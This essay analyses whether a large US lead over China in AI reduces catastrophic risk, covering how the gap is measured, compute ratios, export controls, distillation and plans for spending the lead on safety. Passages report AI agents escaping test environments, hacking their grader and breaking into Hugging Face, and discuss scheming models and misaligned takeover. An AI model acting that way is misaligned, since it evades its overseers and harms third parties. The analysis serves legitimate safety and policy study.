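# Whether a Large US Lead over China in AI Reduces or Increases Catastrophic Risk

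## What the lead is, how large it is, and which dangers are at issue

The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and the best US models have been ahead of the best Chinese ones since at least 2023. Many people in Washington and at AI companies think a longer lead makes the world safer, because the leading country would have time to slow down as its models approach dangerous capabilities. Others argue that a large lead pushes China to race harder or resort to sabotage, that an AI system that its developers can't control is equally dangerous in either country, and that countries with similar capabilities have more reason to agree on limits.

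People who oppose slowing AI development and people who favour it both appeal to the US lead over China. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces a podcast on global risks, quotes him as an example of the view that the country cannot risk slowing down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay. NDTV reported that he also urged democracies in the essay to keep a lead "as large as possible".

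### What counts as a lead

The lead, or gap, is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best US models in reaching the same capability. If a US model first manages a certain kind of cyberattack in January and a Chinese model first manages it in August, the lead on that task is seven months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure the lead in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the laggard's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's present level. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, since the forward-looking gap is a forecast. Arguments about safety usually need the forecast, because they depend on how long the United States would have between building a dangerous system and facing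 a Chinese one. The backward-looking gap equals that time only if China continues to progress at the same pace as the United States did before it.

A compute lead is an advantage in the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and is usually given as a ratio. A country can have a large compute lead even when its rival's best model is close behind its own. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis by Parrack (2026) for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the real US advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, and that the US lead in research is only a few months.

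The lead can also be measured by deployment, meaning how much AI each country puts to work. Parrack derives this partly from compute. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This ratio measures capacity, and actual use may differ. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government services than in being first to build human-level AI. Chinese models have overtaken US ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and the Chinese firm Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told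 TIME that the United States leads on most metrics, but that the best metrics are unavailable.

### Two ways to widen it

A lead grows when China reaches a dangerous level of capability later or when the United States reaches it sooner, and the difference matters. Suppose the United States will reach that level in month 24 and China in month 31.

| Case | US reaches the level | China reaches it | Lead |
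|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| Something delays China by six months | Month 24 | Month 37 | 13 months |
| The United States speeds up by six months | Month 18 | Month 31 | 13 months |

The lead is 13 months in both of the last two rows. When China slips to month 37, the first dangerous system in the world still appears in month 24, so everyone has as long as before to prepare for it. That system appears six months earlier if the United States speeds up to month 18, which leaves everyone six months less to prepare.

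The rows also differ in how long the United States could wait if it stopped just short of the dangerous level until China caught up. In the second row, it could wait until month 37. In the third, it could wait only until month 31, the same as at the start, because the extra six months of lead would all come before month 24. Researchers would have a more capable model to work with during those six months, which may be useful.

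The third row also favors the United States by keeping China's date unchanged. Chinese developers learn from US models, so faster US progress would probably speed up China's progress too. If China then arrived in month 28, the lead would be 10 months, and both dangerous systems would exist sooner than in the starting case.

Real proposals often mix the two. In a post, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, including one in which the United States has kept its compute advantage. In that scenario, policymakers have delayed China by tightening export controls and disrupting distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They have also sped up the adoption of AI in democracies, which adds to the lead in deployment but doesn't necessarily change when anyone's best model becomes dangerous.

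### The gap in months

The most systematic measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score to date and measures how long ago the best US score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

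For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. The US frontier had passed that score in mid-April, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8, so DeepSeek's model trailed by about seven and a half months.

Epoch's series on the two countries stops at about the end of 2025 and dates models by public release, which probably makes the lead look shorter than it is. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, US companies often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's average, for a lead of about nine months. The two months are one writer's personal estimate, but it is hard to dispute that the correction should be upward. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, and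 a method based on release dates misses such a model altogether.

Newer figures mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the United States and China, because the best US models are closed and nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight. The proxy is becoming less accurate as Chinese companies start to keep model weights private, as Alibaba has done with its larger Qwen 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

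Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked at cyberattack skills alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 of June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.
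- In simulated company networks, where a model must carry an attack through many steps by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI regards the simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, and against assuming that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump in cyber capability that two US models made in April 2026. That caution looks justified. The Decoder reported that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but far behind the leading US models. By autumn, Barry's data analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are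 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### Why a gap of 3 percent can be half a year

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, and by that measure it looks tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026. That figure compares two scores on Arena, a public leaderboard on which users choose between two models' answers (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, scored 1,464.

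The 2.7 percent means very little because Arena's scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the same 39-point difference to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. A 39-point difference implies that users would prefer the US model's answer in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. That is a narrow margin, but it reflects which answers people like in ordinary use, and ordinary questions may not reveal a difference in the ability to write an exploit or run a long research project.

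Percentage differences are misleading even on a scale built to track capability. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a difference of 7.4 points, or 5 percent. Epoch AI separately estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 7.4-point gain takes a little over six months.

Converting a score gap into months at the average rate of progress can give the wrong lag. In the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were eight points behind on average, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months, yet Epoch gives the lag as four. The figures can differ because companies release models in steps. Suppose a Chinese model has drawn level with the best US model, and a US company then releases one that scores eight points higher. The score gap is eight points that day, but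 the lag, measured as the time since the best US model was at the Chinese model's level, is only a day. It grows only as time passes without a better Chinese model.

This helps explain why reports from the same year contradict one another. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cited both Sacks's figure of six to nine months and the Stanford finding, which suggested that China had largely erased the US advantage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's research arm put the performance gap at 6 percent that month, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the year before. On 9 October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

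Seven weeks later, the evidence pointed the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from 27 November 2026, cites the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28 percent lower. Part of the change arose because Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse, but the gap may also have really widened. The article reports that the developer of the GLM models has postponed releases because it lacks chips, and that US companies have made distillation harder. It suggests that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, from between three and six. This projection depends on the new obstacles persisting.

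The best-supported estimate of the US lead in general capability is still about seven months by release date, or about nine counting models that US companies have not released. At the end of 2026 the gap seems more likely to be growing than shrinking. It is wider in some skills than in others, so a single number will be wrong for the skill that matters in a given argument.

### The compute lead

Discussions of the US lead in compute mostly use two ratios, 16 to 1 and 9 to 1. The first comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the leading US AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours instead presents 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries. ChinaTalk's account is more specific and fits better with Parrack's figure of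 9 to 1, which compares the two countries. Parrack also gives a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 between a single leading US company and a single Chinese counterpart.

A country's total compute affects how many AI systems it could run in its economy or armed forces. In the race to build the best model, the compute that one developer can gather for its own research matters more, and the US advantage there is much smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can limit a country's total compute more easily than they can stop any one training run.

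The expected lead in months depends on which compute ratio is used. IFP estimates that a 16 to 1 advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months, if every doubling counts the same. By that conversion, 9 to 1 gives roughly 10 months and 3.5 to 1 gives roughly six. China's actual position looks surprisingly good if the expected lead is 13 months, with learning from US models as the main candidate explanation, but it needs little explanation if the expected lead is six months.

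A Chinese research team projected that China's big technology companies would invest one-eighth as much as their US rivals in 2026. Counting all AI-related spending, the team estimated $220 billion for China and $840 billion for the United States, a ratio of about one-quarter (The Korea Times, *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, 2026). Spending is a poor guide to the compute ratio because a dollar may buy different amounts of computing in the two countries.

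### Export controls

The compute lead rests partly on US export controls, which limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The first Trump administration kept the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, out of China. The Biden administration restricted advanced AI chips and more chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023. In December 2024 it added the fast memory that such chips need. The second Trump administration began to loosen the rules on chips in 2025, and in January 2026 it approved sales to China of the H200, one of the US chipmaker Nvidia's best products, though Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying them. Late in 2026 Washington tightened the rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese firms.

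Chip export controls widen the lead mainly by delaying China. They also speed up the United States a little, because US companies are short of chips and, as 80,000 Hours points out, most of the chips that don't go to China go to American customers. The effect may fade. Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may hasten the growth of a Chinese chip industry that no longer depends on foreign suppliers.

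### Four dangers

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, war between great powers, or a lasting loss of human control or freedom. AI could lead to such harm in at least four ways, and a larger US lead could make some of them more likely and others less likely.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its worst outcome is **loss of control**, in which people can no longer correct the system or switch it off. Milder failures have already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's computers. The risk of losing control depends heavily on when someone first builds a sufficiently capable system, in any country, and on how far safety research has advanced by then.

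**Misuse** means that people, whether or not they work for a government, deliberately use AI to do great harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. For this danger, how far open-weight models lag matters more than how far China lags, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once others have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. AISI treats the four to seven months it measured as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers get similar tools without restrictions. Price offers little protection, since at the developers' advertised prices a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and a little over one dollar with a DeepSeek model.

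**Great-power war** would most likely be between the United States and China. It could start with a preventive attack, meaning a strike or sabotage intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Governments considering one would look at more than test scores. Parrack's 9 to 1 ratio, if it held, would let the United States field several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker, and that might alarm a rival more than a model a few months better than its own.

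**Abuse of dominance** is the danger that a government or company with a decisive advantage in AI could use it to coerce other countries or take lasting power over its own country's population. This includes the US government and US companies, which a larger US lead would strengthen, although American debate mostly pictures an authoritarian China in that position.

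## How a lead could buy time for safety work

The main safety argument for a long lead concerns loss of control. A developer that doubts whether it can control its next model has reason to wait and study the problem, but waiting is dangerous if a rival is about to build a similar model. A country that is far enough ahead can wait without falling behind. Its lead then lowers the chance of catastrophe if five things are true:

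1. The danger rises steeply near some level of capability.
2. Safety researchers need models close to that level to do their most useful work.
3. The leader has enough time to spare to put off reaching that level.
4. The leader uses the delay to make its systems safer.
5. The laggard does not reach the level first.

The argument is much weaker if any of these assumptions is false. If danger grew evenly with capability, there would be no particular moment to use a lead. If researchers could learn just as much from weaker, harmless models, they could do the safety work in advance and would need a lead less.

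### Who has made the argument

Amodei made the argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works. Amodei hoped it would produce something like an MRI scan for models, which would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power even in a model that behaved well in tests. He bet that researchers would develop such a scan within five to 10 years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

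He argued that export controls could give researchers more time. If the controls produced a lead of one or two years, the United States and its allies could spend part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If China built such systems at the same time, he expected geopolitical pressure to rule out any slowdown. In a footnote, he doubted that companies would slow down even in democracies, given how much money was at stake.

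A fictional version appears in one of the two endings of AI 2027, a scenario by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project. In that ending, the leading US company, OpenBrain, slows down to make its systems safe. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* reproduces the company's plan. OpenBrain begins with Safer-1, a misaligned model that people can supervise because it reasons in plain English. AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking, while people read the experiment reports, argue about them and try to find a safe way forward. Without AI, hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the same work. The story explains why some people think months could be enough, though it isn't evidence that the plan would work.

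Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Much of its case is about preventing authoritarian governments from setting the rules for AI, and its safety argument is more about reducing competitive pressure than gaining time. If Chinese companies were close behind, US companies would feel pushed to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. *2028* also presents Chinese developers as less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety test results.

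A lead of 12 to 24 months would be roughly two to three times as long as today's, and compute alone probably wouldn't produce the upper end of that range. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At the conversion rate used for the Institute for Progress's 16-to-1 ratio, that would give a lead of about 11 months. Less distillation would lengthen the lead, and Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound as AI does more of the research, but both effects would have to be large to produce a two-year lead.

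### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Calls to pause AI development date back to at least 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense then because developers could not have done much with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A six-month pause would have given researchers more time with those models, but not with the models of 2026.

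Two developments persuaded Amodei that it was time to slow down. The first is that AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, which he believes has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second was the attack on Hugging Face that summer, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that in six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

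Researchers can now study this sort of misbehaviour in real models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. He would also use the time for interpretability, more thorough testing and running AI companies more carefully, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

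Amodei reasoned similarly about legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argued that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. By 2026 he considered the risks clear enough for binding rules, but he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, and he noted that Congress can take several years to act. Waiting for clear evidence makes a delay more useful to researchers but leaves politicians less time to arrange it.

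### How much delay a lead can pay for

A country with a lead can use part of it for safety work and still stay ahead. In the earlier example of a seven-month lead, the United States is due to reach the dangerous level in month 24 and China in month 31. If the United States wants to arrive at least two months before China, it can delay by up to five months to do safety work.

If US developers work at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month. They can do this for ten months, which uses up five months of the lead. They would slow down in month 19, with five months of normal progress left before the dangerous level, and reach that level in month 29 instead of month 24. China would reach it two months later.

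Developing at a different speed would change how long the slowdown lasts but not the total delay. If US developers stopped completely, they would use up the five months in five months. At half speed, researchers would have somewhat more capable models to study as the slowdown went on, whereas during a full stop they would keep studying the same ones.

| Lead | Delay, with two months in reserve | Length of the slowdown at half speed |
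|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 9 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 24 months | 22 months | 44 months |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume Chinese developers keep to their own pace when US developers slow down, although Chinese progress depends partly on US progress. They also assume the United States knows how long its lead is. If the US government believed the lead was seven months when it was really four, and spent five months on safety work, China would reach the dangerous level a month before the United States. A reserve protects against such mistakes, but a two-month reserve would not cover a three-month error.

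The time a lead provides also belongs to the whole country, so a company that slowed down alone could lose its place to another US company long before China caught up. This is one reason Amodei wants AI companies in democracies to agree on common limits, with government help where the law makes that difficult.

Today's lead is too short for the delay Amodei has in mind. In his 2025 essay, he discussed a lead of one or two years, part of which the United States could use for safety work. In his 2026 essay, he discusses a delay of one or two years. If China didn't slow down, a delay that long would require a lead of 14 to 26 months with the same two-month reserve, which is two to nearly four times the current lead. Amodei doesn't want a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States, so he needs either a much longer lead or Chinese cooperation, and he proposes to pursue both.

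A company can also announce a long pause that causes only a short delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

- Companies could wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. If they did this for every improvement from January 2027, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. They would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.
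- A company could instead postpone a pretraining run, the first stage of training a new model, by six weeks while its other research continued. That would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

These medians are very uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. If they are roughly right, a seven-month lead could just about cover the waiting period. Postponing pretraining plausibly causes only a short delay because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them when the run begins.

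### What safety researchers could do with the time

There is little direct evidence on how much safer a few extra months would make an AI system, but the history of interpretability gives some idea of how fast safety research moves. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers could now trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, and that they could do neither a year earlier. He also described an experiment at Anthropic in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

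So a year of research can produce better tools, and those tools can help people find a planted flaw. The experiment didn't test the harder task of finding an unintended flaw in a model capable enough to hide it. Amodei also expected reliable scans to take five to 10 years, and five months is only 4 to 8 percent of that. He would answer that interpretability doesn't have to be finished to be useful, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more of a model's problems.

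Developers may be able to make progress without fully understanding their models. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes that developers audit a model in several ways during training. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would quickly look for the approximate cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They would repeat this until the model appeared well aligned, or change their plans if it kept failing in the same way.

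Extra months would help because each attempt to align a model takes time, and a developer in a hurry might give up after a few. But the method can only be as good as the audits. If a model learned to pass them without being aligned, its developers couldn't tell it from an aligned one, and they would stop too early with or without the extra months.

The post *What's the short timeline plan?* lists suggestions for a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. It describes these suggestions as nowhere near sufficient.

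A company could also spend the time on the wrong problems. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that well-run companies and moderate caution would be enough. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for a company racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If he is right, a company could spend five months making useful improvements to its current models and still not be ready for the next ones.

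### Whether to spend the lead early or late

AI safety researchers often sort their plans by how much governments and companies are willing to do. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project use these labels:

- **Plan A:** the United States and China agree to slow down.
- **Plan B:** they fail to agree, so the United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China and tries to slow China down.
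- **Plan C:** a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead of its nearest competitor, American or foreign, and is willing to slow down for several months.
- **Plan D:** the leading company might keep training more capable systems whatever its safety team thinks.

The size of the lead matters most in Plans B and C. In Plan A, China slows down too, so the United States can delay without using up its lead. In Plan D, the company has little intention of using even a long lead for safety.

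*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises Greenblatt and Larsen's detailed draft advice for Plan C. Under this advice, the company would normally keep improving its models until they can automate both AI research and ongoing technical safety work. It would then pause and use most of its lead to make these models trustworthy before letting them manage the development of their successors, a step Greenblatt and Larsen call handoff. It would keep some of the lead for this last stage so that the AIs could also work carefully while competitors were catching up.

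They prefer a late pause because more capable AIs can do more of the safety research. If AI made this research three times as fast, five months would produce as much as 15 months at the normal pace. Researchers could also study the very systems they were worried about, as Amodei recommends.

The plan involves serious risk before the pause begins, because the company would be using AIs that are capable enough to do real damage and might be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who run them. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control at this stage in return for more time later, but they would pause earlier if the company could no longer supervise its AIs safely.

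Faster AIs might also help less than the threefold example suggests. Greenblatt and Larsen expect people's ability to understand the research to eventually limit its speed, because people have to check the work of AIs they don't yet trust. If checking a result takes a person a week, an AI that produces it in an hour instead of a day saves little time.

A late pause also depends on the company recognising when to begin. Greenblatt and Larsen predict that companies will go past the level at which they should have stopped. With a longer lead, a company could slow down before it reached the critical level and still have months of its lead left afterwards. A 12-month lead might therefore be more than twice as useful as a six-month one, since the company would no longer have to pick exactly the right moment to pause.

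Other preparations don't depend on having advanced models. Governments can write laws, set up agencies to test AI and improve the security of data centres now. Some of that work will take years however capable AI becomes, which is a good reason to start early. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare. But most of these preparations don't require developers to slow down, so the United States could make them without giving up any of its lead, and keep the lead for research that does need advanced models.

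### Whether months are enough

Lifland doubts that a lead of months could make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and he doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. He therefore thinks the United States will probably need an agreement with China. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of what the group thinks should happen, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That delay is 24 times as long as the five months the United States could gain by using a seven-month lead.

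Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much safety to aim for. Amodei expects an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. A hypothetical cut from 40 percent to 20 percent would do that, but it would leave a risk that almost nobody would call very small. Amodei also believes that the risk can become very small without a halt to AI development, and Lifland disagrees.

The value of a longer lead depends on how quickly extra time stops helping. If most of the benefit comes from simple measures, such as running tests that companies would otherwise skip, the first few months will help most. The United States could get much of that benefit with its current lead, and extending the lead to two years would add less. If safety research needs a decade to make much difference, neither a five-month nor a 22-month delay will be enough. A large lead is most valuable if researchers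 need more than about five months but less than two years.

No one has measured which of these is closest to the truth. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan assumes a responsible company with up to a year's lead, yet *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* still describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome". This is the judgement of two people, who call their roadmap a very rough draft and expect real companies to behave less reasonably than the plan recommends. But it counts against the idea that a lead of several months makes the world safe, particularly because they have worked out in detail how a company might use one.

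A US slowdown also does not by itself make Chinese systems safer. In the earlier example, the United States delays its dangerous system until month 29, but China still builds one in month 31. If the Chinese system is misaligned, the US delay helps only if US researchers have found a way to protect people from it.

Leading developers might find an inexpensive way to align AI, which Chinese developers would have good reason to adopt. Amodei also hopes that well-built AI systems will be among the best defences against badly built ones. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that if safe development remains slow and expensive, competitors who are racing hard will refuse the safer methods. The leader would then have to stay ahead of them indefinitely, get governments to restrict them or sabotage their work. A Chinese company that is already seven months behind would find it especially hard to accept a method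 that slowed it down further.

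## Whether slowing down would use up the lead

A seven-month lead allows a five-month delay with two months left over, if China keeps its pace while the United States slows down. But Chinese developers learn a lot from US models and research, and a US slowdown would leave them with less to learn from. If they slowed down too, the same lead would last longer.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist drafting behind another. Drafting cyclists keep up with less effort because the rider ahead blocks the wind. In AI, drafting covers all the ways a follower advances faster because someone is ahead.

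### How Chinese developers draft

The best-documented way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and saves much of the cost of working out how to do the tasks. US companies increasingly teach their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that such techniques now take up more than half of US companies' computing, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese company can train on the successful solutions without paying for the failed attempts. In one DeepSeek experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from the company's own most powerful model raised the small model's score on a maths test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

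In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (Toner 2026, testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee). MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps by itself. In September Anthropic described much larger campaigns, in which five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. About 151 million of them went to Alibaba, which targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

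These are Anthropic's own counts, and they measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Much of that use produces small, cheap models for particular jobs, and distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

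Some developers think distillation matters less than it used to. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, argues that the copied data mostly gives a model a start before reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. Chinese companies could also pay experts in China to write similar data, though that would be slower and more expensive. If this is right, losing access to US models would set China back once rather than keep slowing it down.

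Ideas also spread between companies, because researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct other companies' methods from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something works can be enough to prompt rivals to build it. Several other companies built their own reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who thought DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had never come out.

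A follower also pays less for data because it can wait for prices to fall. US companies buy new datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning at a premium, and the sellers often offer the same material to others months later for far less.

China also benefits from access to US chips, but slower US research wouldn't take those chips away. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If US companies slowed down by renting fewer chips, and Chinese companies were allowed to rent them instead, China might even speed up.

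### What happened when US companies tried to stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 percent less data because of its measures. OpenAI says that people it employed to attack its defences now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Anthropic has also begun charging for suspicious requests that its models refuse to answer. Hindustan Times reports that the whole effort may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

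Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around these defences. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Other models improved a great deal when trained on these reconstructions. Much of the useful data in coding also remains visible. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer sees each action, and a Chinese company can check whether the resulting code works before training on it.

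If distilling US models helps Chinese developers keep up, blocking it should slow them down, and there are early signs that it has. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu, also called Z.AI, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, which one person familiar with the matter attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. But the same person expected a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, to push the release into 2027. The gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to 12 months or more if it lost all overseas computing.

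Both restrictions arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much of any delay comes from lost distillation. Chan told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that he expects blocking distillation to affect post-training sooner, which refines a model's skills for intermediate releases. He expects limits on computing power to affect mainly pretraining, and therefore the next flagship models. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, in the month GLM-5.5 was due.

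### How many months distillation is worth

The most widely cited estimate comes from the think tank IFP, as described by ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that the 16-to-1 compute ratio should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation recovers about half of that for China, leaving a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the measured average of seven. Distillation would then help Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips.

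The agreement with the measured gap is less reassuring than it looks. If the ratio between individual companies is the right one, the expected lead is only about six months, which leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. If the true lead, counting unreleased models, is nine months, only about four of the 13 months are missing.

The conversion from compute to months can be checked against how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the data are averaged. A company with one-sixteenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's current level in 12 months at the first rate and in about eight at the second. These figures are reasonably close to IFP's 13 months, although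 some of the models that needed less compute may have benefited from distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing the assumptions behind such estimates can shift some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

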